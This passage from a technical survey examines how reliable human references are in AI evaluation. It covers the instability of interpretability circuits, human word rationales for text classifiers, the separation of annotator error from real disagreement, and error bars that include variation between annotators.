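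Some of the instability comes from the model. Even when the researchers measured a connection's effect exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With the fast approximations, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The search then uses a cut-off on these noisy scores to include or exclude each connection, so small changes in scores near the cut-off add or remove connections.

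The choice of settings mattered even more in some cases. On the IOI task in a version of Llama 3.2, one pair of settings gave circuits of six and nine connections that had only one in common, a Jaccard index of 0.071. But all the circuits in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them was a good explanation. Rewording the prompts gave a higher average index, 0.799, though that figure leaves out one of the three tasks.

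Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They tested automatic searches, not the Redwood team's manual analysis. But the manual circuit also depends on a particular set of prompts and replacements, and nobody can calculate its stability from a single published answer.

The method of comparison can make two circuits look more similar than they are. In July 2026, Sheng and Fu trained small models to predict the next step in simple logical proofs and compared a standard model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, and the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666. However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by head number, which favours the same heads in both models.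 When the researchers broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, though the circuits and scores were unchanged.

Comparing groups of connections instead gave an index of 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline. Repeated searches of a single model reached 0.78 to 0.80, but a random baseline of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap score therefore means little without its random baseline. Sheng and Fu ask authors to report that baseline along with the type of circuit, the rules for selecting components and breaking ties, and the level at which they compare circuits. Their ranking of training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits did stay the same across several variants of the search.

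One remedy is to keep only the components that survive many searches. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*, run the search on what remains, and repeat this many times. They include a component if it appears in more than a share *t* of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than a share *t*, and otherwise leave it undecided. With high confidence, the included and excluded components would then stay the same after any *r* additions, removals or substitutions of examples, where *r* is

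log(1.5 − *t*) / log *p*

rounded down. If *p* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.95, the guarantee covers five changes. On language tasks, including IOI, the circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. A search with a consistent bias will still make the same mistake in every run, though.

### Models with a circuit by construction

InterpBench removes the need for a human reference by reversing the process. Gupta and colleagues start with a circuit and train a model to use it. The benchmark has 86 such models, 85 of which implement short programs. A tool called Tracr can already turn a program directly into a language model's architecture, but most of the weights in such a model are zero, so a search method that works on it might fail on an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a new model in three steps:

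1. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new model.
2. They replace a component's activity with its activity on another input, make the same replacement in the program, and train the model to give the program's output.
3. They also replace the activity of components that have no assigned step, and penalise the model if its output changes.

Without the last step, the unassigned components could perform part of the computation, and the supposed circuit would be incomplete. Training of the 16 main models continued until every test replacement had the intended effect.

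When a model's circuit is known, researchers can count a search method's errors without worrying that the reference circuit is wrong. On these models, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison that relied on circuits identified by people was much less conclusive.

A method that succeeds on InterpBench may still fail on a naturally trained model. Each InterpBench model does only one task, using a circuit that follows a program written by a person or GPT-4. Ordinary training may not produce such orderly circuits. Gupta and colleagues checked realism on 11 tasks by removing the components that ACDC had rejected. The resulting changes in accuracy were closer to those in naturally trained models than the changes in Tracr's models were, but this shows only that InterpBench's models are more realistic than Tracr's.

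The benchmark's IOI model, for example, has six layers and implements a simplified version of the Redwood team's circuit, with three kinds of head that each take up a whole layer. The circuit is correct for that model whether or not the team was right about GPT-2, but finding it is much easier than finding 26 heads among GPT-2's 144.

Geng and colleagues also found that faithfulness was wrong less often on InterpBench. With resampling, it ranked the worse of two automatically found circuits higher in 8.7% of pairs there, compared with 18.0% for the four tasks with human references. The tasks and models differ, so training may not be the only cause, but a researcher who tested the score only on InterpBench would probably underestimate its error rate.

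Even a known circuit can be hard to write down. When Geng and colleagues copied the connections that InterpBench lists for one task, the resulting circuit omitted some of its components' contributions to the output. Reproducing the original behaviour took 587 connections instead of 30. They left out the IOI model because they could not solve the same problem for it.

### Words that people mark as reasons

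For decisions about texts, the human reference is usually a rationale, the set of words an annotator marks as the reason for a label. An explanation method also picks out words, and researchers judge those words on plausibility, which is how closely they match the annotator's, and faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model used. As with circuits, researchers test faithfulness by intervening on the model, so they don't need human marks for it.

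*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) gives agreement figures for three datasets used to test plausibility. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled by sentiment, CoLA contains sentences labelled for grammaticality, and HateXplain contains social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The last row of the table comes from *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Krippendorff's alpha | Basis |
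|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.84 | Two people checking a model's marks on 195 examples |
| CoLA | 0.64 | Two people checking a model's marks on 51 examples |
| HateXplain, as Mihaila reports it | 0.46 | Three annotators per post, probably for the labels |
| HateXplain, as Muscato and colleagues report it | 0.49 | Marked words |

Mihaila's main text describes the SST-2 and CoLA test sets as independently annotated by two people, but according to the appendix, they verified marks that a language model had written, on a subset of the test examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same for the training data. If both annotators left most of the marks in place, they would agree because they started from the same marks. The agreement figures of 0.84 and 0.64 may therefore overstate how well two people would agree if they started with unmarked sentences.

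Mihaila took the 0.46 from the original paper, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). *HateXplain* reports it right after explaining how a majority vote decides each post's label, and before describing how annotators marked words, so it appears to measure agreement on the labels. For agreement on the marked words, 0.49 is the better figure. The annotators had different tasks, so the table doesn't show that people agree much better on reasons for sentiment than on reasons for hate.

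HateXplain used an unusually large pool of annotators. Mathew and colleagues tested 621 crowdworkers and selected 253 to label about 20,000 posts. Three people labelled each post, and if the majority called it hateful or offensive, two or three people marked the words that justified that label. They had to do this even if they had voted against the label, and sometimes they were not the people who had labelled the post. Some of the disagreement over words may therefore come from people justifying a label they had not chosen.

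### Merged marks and graded marks

Most later work merges the marks by keeping only the words a majority chose. Muscato and colleagues give the example of a post about immigration in which three annotators marked nine different words. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", two marked "illegal" and "liberal", and "culture", "refugees" and "idiot" got one mark each. Merging keeps the first six words as equally important and drops the other three. Graded marks keep all nine, with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The annotator who marked "idiot" was the one who called the post offensive rather than hateful, so merging removes the only trace of that reading.

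This happens often, because annotators mark quite different words. On HateXplain, the average Jaccard index between two annotators' marks is 0.35. At that level of overlap, two people who each mark six words would have about three in common.

Muscato and colleagues compared two ways of training a classifier to focus on the marked words. MRP trains it first to predict hidden marks and then to predict the labels, while SRA trains it on both together. They used each method with merged marks and with graded marks, then measured plausibility with an overlap score and a ranking score. The overlap score requires a cut-off that divides words into chosen and not chosen. The ranking score measures how well the model ranks marked words above unmarked ones and doesn't depend on a cut-off.

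| Method and training marks, HateXplain | Overlap score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| MRP, merged | 0.141 | 0.745 |
| MRP, graded | 0.498 | 0.435 |
| SRA, merged | 0.539 | 0.753 |
| SRA, graded | 0.530 | 0.798 |

For MRP, the two scores lead to opposite conclusions about which marks to train on. SRA is more plausible than MRP by both scores, so that comparison is safer. Which method is more faithful depends on the test. When the researchers kept only the words the model had chosen, SRA's confidence in its answer changed by at most about 0.03, while even the best version of MRP lost about 0.07. When they weighted every word by the model's attention to it, MRP lost 0.09 to 0.20 and SRA lost 0.23 to 0.34.

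Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations generally do better, but the evidence is mixed. On a Portuguese dataset where two experts had marked the words, SRA scored higher on plausibility with merged marks (overlap 0.716 against 0.429, ranking 0.831 against 0.814). On HateXplain, the highest overlap score, 0.557, went to a version of SRA that had learned from randomly sampled words. The graded versions also kept the annotators' divided labels, so the marks may not be the only reason for a difference. Each result comes from a single random seed, which makes small gaps unreliable.

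The researchers also asked five people to score 40 of the model's explanations directly, and the scorers often disagreed too. For one post, their plausibility scores ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. They also scored faithfulness, although someone who sees only the text, the label and the highlighted words can do little more than guess what the model used.

### What people mark and what the model used

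Two measures test whether a set of words reflects the model's decision. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a post is hateful. If its confidence falls to 30% without the marked words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 85% confident with the marked words alone, sufficiency is 0.05.

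Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied these tests to human marks in six datasets, and the marks often did poorly. Removing the marked words lowered the confidence of RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. In five of the six datasets, the marked words alone were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models. The same human marks can therefore suit one model and not another, so they don't simply record what models use.

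Some of these failures come from annotators missing relevant text. In one comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one, and removing it changed the model's confidence by just 0.001 because the other remained. Others come from the test itself. For a harmless comment, annotators correctly marked nothing, and this empty explanation scored as almost perfectly sufficient because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both measures by comparing them with the model's response to an empty text.

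Mihaila prefers plausibility as a standard, partly because deleting words produces unnatural texts that may confuse a model. This objection is fair and resembles the problem Geng and colleagues found with circuits. But being easier to test doesn't make plausibility a better measure of faithfulness. Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, learns from words that people marked, then predicts marks on a new task. It matches human marks better than 13 established methods on all three datasets, which is what it was trained to do. This is useful for showing people the words they would expect, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on those words. On CoLA, random marks scored 0.387, higher than any of the established methods, and ExpNet scored 0.468 with a margin of error of 0.079.

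The difference matters most when a model is right for a bad reason. Mathew and colleagues note that hate speech classifiers may call a comment toxic just because it mentions a group that is often attacked. If such a classifier flags a post that insults that group, a faithful explanation would highlight the group's name, which would seem implausible to annotators who had marked the insult. A method that highlighted the insult would score better but hide the flaw in the classifier.

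## Telling annotator error from real disagreement

When two annotators label the same reply differently, one of them may have misclicked, the instructions may allow both answers, the reply may lack context, or the two people may hold different values. Each cause needs a different remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as annotator error and rejected the work of large groups of annotators without paying them. If the instructions were unclear, new annotators would disagree just as much.

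A series of checks can help separate these causes. Repeat tests should come before any discussion, because annotators who have heard their colleagues' reasons can no longer give an independent second answer.

### Show the same people the same items again

Suppose 30% of the labels for a reply are "harmful" and 70% are "safe". Two different annotators will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If everyone has a fixed opinion, nobody will change their answer on a repeat. If everyone is undecided and says "harmful" at random 30% of the time, people will contradict themselves 42% of the time too. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general rule that covers both cases. If *p* is a person's probability of saying "harmful", then

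disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × (variance of *p* across people)

If annotators disagree with each other on 42% of items and contradict themselves on 12% of repeats, the remaining 30 points come from lasting differences between them. Annotators who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are, and Harvey and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed rule for how long to wait before repeating an item.

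*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators score the same pairs of responses twice. To limit the effect of memory, the second scoring came after a delay and showed each pair in reverse order. Annotators changed their scores by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Different annotators' scores correlated at 0.69 for the responses' form but only 0.45 for their meaning. The annotators seem to have had steady but differing views about meaning. However, the rule above can't be applied here, because score changes and correlations are different measures.

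The repeated items should be a random sample. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts, including many on which their first scores had been far apart. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more strongly than with their own earlier scores. Agreement was bound to improve somewhat, because large gaps are partly due to chance and tend to shrink on a second attempt.

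If people contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, the labels mostly reflect slips or unsettled opinions. Shorter sessions and more ratings per item should then help.

### Have annotators re-judge their disputes

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one text makes another true, false or neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. In one of the 500 items, the first text says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had answered "true" and another "false". Both later rejected their own reasons, which left "neither", since the first text gives no upper limit.

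On 188 items (37.6%), at least one label was later rejected by everyone who had given it. Removing the reasons that annotators rejected from their own work raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the reasons that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, but that filter removes unpopular labels and so increases agreement by design. After annotators withdrew their own mistakes, the average item still had 1.50 different labels, down from 1.76, so these mistakes explain some of the variation but not most of it. The items came from a collection already known to divide annotators, so ordinary data may contain fewer such errors.

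Some annotators give different answers that are both right. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, sorted their own disagreements into errors, compatible answers and subjective readings. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. A form that lets annotators choose several answers would keep compatible answers from being counted as disagreements.

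Other disputes show that the instructions are unclear. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find and fix gaps in the guidelines before five people labelled each item. The researchers argue that the remaining disagreement is real because all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence because, with five possible labels, annotators guessing at random would all differ on only 3.8% of items. A better test would be to ask the annotators what they think the disputed rule means.

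### Look for annotators who are consistently stricter

If annotators judge the same items, or random samples of them, large differences in how often they say "harmful" show that some are stricter than others, but not why. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a benchmark about online shoppers' intentions, excluded annotators who overwhelmingly chose one side of the scale whatever the item, treating this as a sign of low engagement. The same rule might have excluded the psychiatrist who had a clear reason for giving almost every reply a 2 for boundaries.

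Developers should therefore ask a strict annotator for reasons before removing them. If the annotator has misread a rule, retraining may be enough. If the annotator understands the rule and sets a higher standard, removing them changes whose judgment the benchmark represents.

### See where the disagreement gathers

Disagreement concentrated on certain items often points to a fault in those items. In *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for assistants that remember past conversations, two annotators independently marked the same 31 of 200 items as not self-contained. Of these, 26 came from two late rounds of generation meant to fill a quota. Adding annotators would not have fixed these items. The developers dropped 39 items after discussion, but the benchmark's author led that discussion and was one of the two annotators.

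Disagreement can also depend on who the annotators are. Some DICES annotators judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow the task, which calls for clearer instructions. They classify the dispute over chatbots that change the subject as a policy gap, because the policy has no rule on whether that is an adequate response.

Chew and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether annotators share one truth. They modelled who accepted whose reasons in the second round of VariErr NLI and found a variance of 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges and 0.23 between pairings of a reason's writer and its judge. They conclude that the annotators hold individual truths, but their criterion for this requires pairings to matter much more than items, and here the variance for pairings was smaller. The pairings also include people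 judging their own reasons, and there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues warn that such patterns can't prove that several views are valid, because annotators may agree with one another consistently if they share a shortcut or the same training.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People contradict themselves about as often as each other | Slips or unsettled opinions | Shorten sessions and collect more ratings |
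| People withdraw their labels when they see the reasons | Slips | Correct the labels but keep the originals |
| People are consistent but read a rule differently | Unclear instructions | Rewrite the rule and relabel the affected items |
| Nearly everyone wavers on the same items | Ambiguous items or missing context | Add context, or mark the items as ambiguous |
| People or groups differ consistently and understand the rule in the same way | Differing values or expertise | Keep the separate labels and decide openly whose standard applies |

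Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear instructions and differing values are often hard to separate. Clarifying a rule against "offensive language" means deciding whose sense of offence counts. Annotators may then agree because they are following the rule, while the chatbot's users remain as divided as before.

### The Dawid-Skene model

When nobody can ask the annotators again, a statistical model can estimate their errors from the labels alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best-known one for patient records in which the true answer is unavailable. It assumes that each item has one true label and that each annotator has fixed error rates. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset that used the model, describes the procedure as a loop:

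1. Estimate the most likely label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these labels to estimate each annotator's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the labels.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results settle.

Suppose 10% of items are harmful. Annotator A correctly labels 90% of harmful items and 90% of safe ones. B and C each correctly label only 60% of harmful items but 95% of safe ones. To recalculate a label, the model multiplies the share of harmful items by the probability of each annotator's vote if the item is harmful. It does the same for "safe" and compares the two products.

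| Votes | If harmful | If safe | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B say harmful, C says safe | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0216 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0043 | 0.83 |
| B and C say harmful, A says safe | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0036 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0020 | 0.64 |

A majority vote treats the two cases alike. The model gives the second item a lower probability of being harmful because A rarely misses harm, so a "safe" from A is strong evidence that the item is safe. To update the error rates, the model counts the first item as 0.83 of a harmful item and 0.17 of a safe one. This adds 0.83 of a missed harm to C's error count and 0.17 of a false alarm to both A's and B's.

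The model's most probable category can also differ from the majority's choice. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two of three annotators choose a category, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11 because the category is rare and those two often choose it wrongly.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the model on 1,500 simulated items with known answers and 12 simulated annotators, two of whom were usually wrong. The model recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than a majority vote did. The advantage grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, as B and C do. This is good evidence for tasks where, as in the simulation, every item has a right answer.

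### How the model misreads a principled minority

With no outside source of truth, the model scores annotators by how closely their labels match those of their peers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels".

Suppose ten annotators label 1,000 replies. They all regard 100 as harmful and 800 as safe. The other 100 are jokes about disabled people, which two annotators consider harmful and eight do not. Each annotator accidentally mislabels 5% of replies. The model must give each joke one true label, and "safe" fits the votes far better. It then estimates that the two dissenters wrongly flag about 15% of safe replies, compared with 5% for the others, although all ten apply their own standards equally carefully.

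When only the two dissenters, a fifth of the annotators, flag a joke, the model puts the probability of harm below one in a billion. This figure is the model's confidence in a single label, not the share of people who hold a view. The dissenters' votes also count for less on every other reply. A "harmful" vote from one of the other eight annotators multiplies the odds of harm by 19, while the same vote from a dissenter multiplies them by only about 6.

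Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found the same problem in a larger simulation. They created 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority with different opinions on some items, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the share of divisive items rose, the Dawid-Skene model kept recovering the majority's opinions but missed more and more of the minority's. Their model, NUTMEG, which estimates a separate true label for each group, recovered most of both groups' opinions.

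NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as input and assumes that everyone within a group agrees apart from errors, so it would still treat a dissenter's label within a group as an error. It also needs enough labels from each group. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, NUTMEG recovered its opinions with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. When the minority made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach that accuracy.

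### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Li and colleagues interviewed safety benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026 and found them divided over how to handle annotator disagreement. P1, an industry developer, wanted the field to work harder on reliability, calling it "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". P2, an academic who works on mental health, had used training, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring experts closer to agreement. P5, from industry, pointed out that people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and thought a benchmark should cover the full range of views. The researchers conducted only five interviews and recruited mainly through their professional network and social media posts, so the interviews illustrate these positions but don't show how common each is.

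One argument for reducing disagreement is that much of it is error, as shown by the labels annotators withdrew in VariErr NLI. Developers also need a definite rule to judge a chatbot against, and they can't get one from labels that follow no common rule.

The opposing position, often called perspectivism, holds that subjective questions may have several valid answers and that datasets should keep them, for instance as a distribution of labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) argues that even a model that accounts for annotator differences hides how much people disagreed if it ends with a single label. It trained classifiers to predict each annotator's label separately. On seven subjective tasks, these classifiers did as well as or better than the baseline models, and their uncertainty matched the annotators' disagreement more closely. This shows that keeping the separate labels need not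 reduce accuracy.

Critics object that keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how different groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. For politeness, training on every annotator's raw labels gave worse predictions than training on NUTMEG's cleaned group labels, and often worse than training on majority-vote labels. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. The test used new annotators, so learning the original annotators' quirks helped little. The results support cleaning the data, but only for politeness.

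Automatic cleaning may remove the minority views that perspectivists want to keep. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) found that the labels that are hardest for a classifier to fit, which automatic methods often treat as errors, tend to be minority opinions. Repeat tests and re-judging are safer because they let annotators identify their own mistakes.

### A fact and an insult

Two examples from Chew and colleagues show where each position works. In one, annotators label the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true or false. In the other, they label the remark "You're being ridiculous" as offensive or not. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators call the claim true, and 70 of 100 call the remark inoffensive.

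The developers should correct the 30 wrong answers about the Venus claim. The annotators who gave them would withdraw them after checking an astronomy book, so the correction would discard nothing of value. If the developers kept the distribution of answers as the target, a model that was 70% sure of the claim would score better than one that was certain of it.

No book can settle whether the remark is offensive. If the 30 annotators who called it offensive understand the task and give the same answer a month later, replacing their labels with "not offensive" would hide that three in ten people in the pool object. A content filter that never flagged such remarks would then get a perfect score on them. Group discussion might produce a unanimous label, but perhaps only because the minority gave way. The distribution of labels is the better record here, although a developer who has to allow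 or block the remark must still decide how many objections are enough to block it.

The Dawid-Skene model can't distinguish the two cases because its only input is the votes. If the annotators' past records were the same, it would assign the same probability to "true" as to "not offensive".

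## Putting annotators into the error bars

A different group of annotators would have given different labels and changed the benchmark's score, whether annotators disagree because of slips or because of values. Most published error bars leave out this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which urges developers to report standard errors with their scores, gives formulas for one model, for two models on the same questions, and for questions that come in related clusters. These formulas measure how much a score would change with a new sample of questions. That is enough for arithmetic, where anyone would mark an answer the same way, but a harm rate also depends on who labeled the answers.

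An items-only error bar treats the items as random (a sample from a larger set) and the annotators as fixed (the only people whose judgment matters). Treating annotators as fixed is right when, for example, a company's three policy staff define what counts as harmful, because the score doesn't need to account for anyone else's labels. But most benchmarks are used to support a broader claim, such as that a chatbot is harmful 20% of the time, rather than that three particular people thought so, and for that claim the annotators are a sample too.

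*Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive text, uses a model that gives each annotator a separate baseline, known as a random intercept. It recommends doing so even for less subjective tasks, and even if the baselines turn out to be similar, because the ratings are grouped by annotator and by item.

### An error bar with three parts

In a crossed design, where every annotator judges every item, the variance of the average rating is

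Vᵢ/N + Vₐ/R + Vₑ/(N × K)

Vᵢ, Vₐ and Vₑ are the variances for items, annotators and remaining error, as in the ICC, and K equals R because every annotator judges every item. The standard error is the square root of the total, and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times the standard error.

Suppose three annotators judge 1,000 chatbot replies and find a harm rate of 20%. Across the population of annotators, overall harm rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For yes-or-no labels, the item and error terms add up to about 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.00016, which gives the usual margin of error of 2.5 points. The annotator term is 0.05² / 3 = 0.00083, about five times as large. Including it raises the margin to 6.2 points.

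| Items | Annotators | Items-only margin | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |

Collecting ten times as many items shrinks the published margin of error to about a third of its size, but it barely changes the full margin, because the annotator term does not depend on the number of items.

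The formula must change when some annotators do more work than others. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) gives a general version for incomplete data, in which the sum of the annotators' squared shares of the ratings replaces the 1/R in the annotator term. If three people give 800 ratings each and 97 others share the remaining 600, R is 100, but the sum is 0.214, the same as for 4.7 people with equal workloads. A dataset's annotator count can therefore make its score look far better supported than it is.

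### Why three annotators are too few to measure the spread

The example treated the 5-point spread as known, but developers have to estimate it from the annotators they hired. As with the three psychiatrists, three people give only a rough estimate, and the 95% interval around 5 points runs from about 2.6 to 31. A standard correction for so few annotators would widen the margin in the example from 6.2 to about 10 points. Three annotators who happen to be equally strict would produce a small margin, even though a fourth might be much stricter or more lenient.

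A larger study of the same task would help estimate the spread between annotators, but the spread varies too much between tasks to use an estimate from a different one. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, attributes 27% to 33% of the variance in practitioners' ratings to differences in how strictly they rated. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4%. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), in which three annotators scored code against a set rubric, found a variance of 0.0014 between annotators and 2.80 for the remaining error. Even if the true standard deviation between annotators were six times the estimate, it would be small compared with that error. Detailed criteria for checkable work probably leave less room for differences in strictness than a question like "Is this harmful?"

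### What cancels when two models share annotators

Developers often care more about the gap between two models than about either model's score. If the same annotators judge both models' replies to the same prompts, the formula applies to the differences between the paired ratings. An annotator who adds 10 points to both models' harm rates then doesn't change the gap, and neither does a prompt that raises both rates equally.

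*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual paired standard error, √(variance of the differences / N). This formula removes the question difficulty that the models share, but it has no annotator term. Omitting that term would be safe only if all annotators saw the same gap between the models. If one annotator dislikes long answers and another likes them, their gaps differ, and the variance of those gaps is divided only by the number of annotators, R.

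With each annotator's labels, anyone can check this by calculating the gap separately for each annotator. Suppose three annotators put chatbot X's harm rate above chatbot Y's by 1, 4 and 7 points. The average gap is 4 points and its standard error is 3/√3, or 1.7 points. With only three observations, the 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to 11.5 points, so the data can't establish that X is worse, even though all three annotators gave it the higher harm rate.

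An annotator's strictness may not cancel out when two chatbots are compared using yes-or-no labels. Suppose 10% of chatbot X's replies are clearly harmful and 20% are borderline, while 20% of chatbot Y's are clearly harmful and 5% are borderline. A lenient annotator who passes every borderline reply gives X a harm rate of 10% and Y a rate of 20%. A strict annotator who flags them all gives X 30% and Y 25%. The annotators disagree about which chatbot is safer, even though neither favors one over the other.

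### Eight models and three annotators

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (September 2026), Sadab and Sakhawat reanalysed a benchmark of their own in which annotators' preferences decided the result. Eight language models each expressed the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers all rated every output from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The task is unrelated to safety, but few studies have a complete crossed design with several models, which makes it possible to separate the annotators' strictness from their preferences between models.

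An ordinary paired test over the sentences found a significant difference (p below 0.05) in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treated each annotator's gap between the two models as one observation found none. All three annotators favoured the same model in only five pairs, fewer than the seven expected if each had chosen at random.

A test of all eight models together gave the same contrast. The differences between models were highly significant when compared with the residual noise in individual ratings (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but not when compared with how much the annotators disagreed about the models (p = 0.76).

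The annotators disagreed partly because they treated length differently. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. The models averaged between 2.6 and almost 5 emojis, so the first annotator's tendency to rate longer outputs higher could separate the models with the longest and shortest outputs by about 0.8 points, more than twice the 0.34-point gap between the best and worst models.

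Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators at the current number of sentences, and that with three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough. The conclusion about three annotators follows from the formula, but 27 is probably too low. Judging by their published figures, they counted the entire observed spread between models as real. Disagreement among the annotators would by itself produce a spread at least that large, so the usual estimate of the real spread is zero, and no panel can reliably rank equally good models. The study doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a test with three annotators has little power. All three were also university-educated and of similar age.

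### Simulating an ideal model and a slightly worse one

The formula covers averages. Many benchmarks instead compare a model's answers with human labels and report accuracy or another measure, for which no simple formula may exist. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, built a simulator for this case. It creates human ratings and two models whose quality is known in advance:

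1. For each of 1,000 items, draw an average rating and a spread, then draw five human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Draw five responses per item for model A from the same distribution as the human ratings, which makes A an ideal model.
3. Do the same for model B, but first shift each item's average by a random amount up to a chosen limit, which makes B slightly worse.
4. Score both models by how closely they match the human ratings, and record the difference between their scores.
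5. Mix the two models' responses for each item, draw two new "models" from the mixture, and record the difference between those.

Repeating this many times gives a p-value, the chance that two models drawn from the mixture would differ at least as much as A and B do. A researcher with real data has only one test set and must estimate the p-value by resampling it. The simulator can generate thousands of new test sets, so Wein and colleagues could compare the estimate with the true p-value.

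Wein and colleagues tried six ways of resampling and eight measures of closeness. With shifts of up to 0.05, redrawing the items and keeping all five responses to each came within 0.002 of the true p-value. Using only the first response to each item gave an error of 0.063, which is larger than the usual threshold for significance. Both errors are for whichever measure worked best. A researcher wouldn't know that measure beforehand, so typical errors would be larger. They recommend redrawing items with all their responses and counting the items on which each model comes closer to the human average.

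The simulator draws the human ratings for each item separately, so an annotator's strictness doesn't carry over from one item to the next, and Vₐ is in effect zero. Redrawing only the items is enough under that assumption, but it would miss the largest term in the 20% harm rate example.

### Resampling the people as well as the items

Pandita and colleagues kept the comparison of an ideal model with a worse one but replaced the invented ratings with real ones from annotators who could be followed across items. Their method is a multi-level bootstrap. A bootstrap draws repeatedly from the existing data with replacement, so that some entries appear twice and others not at all, and measures how much the result varies. For a crossed dataset such as DICES-350, one round works as follows:

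1. Draw a set of items with replacement.
2. Draw a set of annotators with replacement, and keep these annotators' ratings of the drawn items as the human reference.
3. Create the ideal model from the same items and a new draw of annotators.
4. Create the worse model in the same way, then alter a fixed share of its responses at random.
5. Calculate how much better the ideal model matches the reference.

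They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the results with rounds in which the two models' responses were mixed. If step 2 draws a strict annotator twice, that person's ratings count twice on every item, as if the benchmark had happened to hire two strict people.

A second version, run for comparison, draws new annotators separately for each item. Strict and lenient annotators then average out across items, which makes the results look more certain. A third version, for data collected in batches, draws batches first, then items and annotators within each batch. One such dataset has 107,620 social media comments, with the same people rating each batch of 20 for toxicity.

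The table gives the smallest number of ratings at which the ideal model was significantly better. "Average error" is the average distance between the model's label distribution and the reference's.

| Data and measure | Responses altered | Annotators not tracked | Annotators tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| DICES, average error | 30% | 1,000 (p = 0.020) | 1,000 (p = 0.032) |
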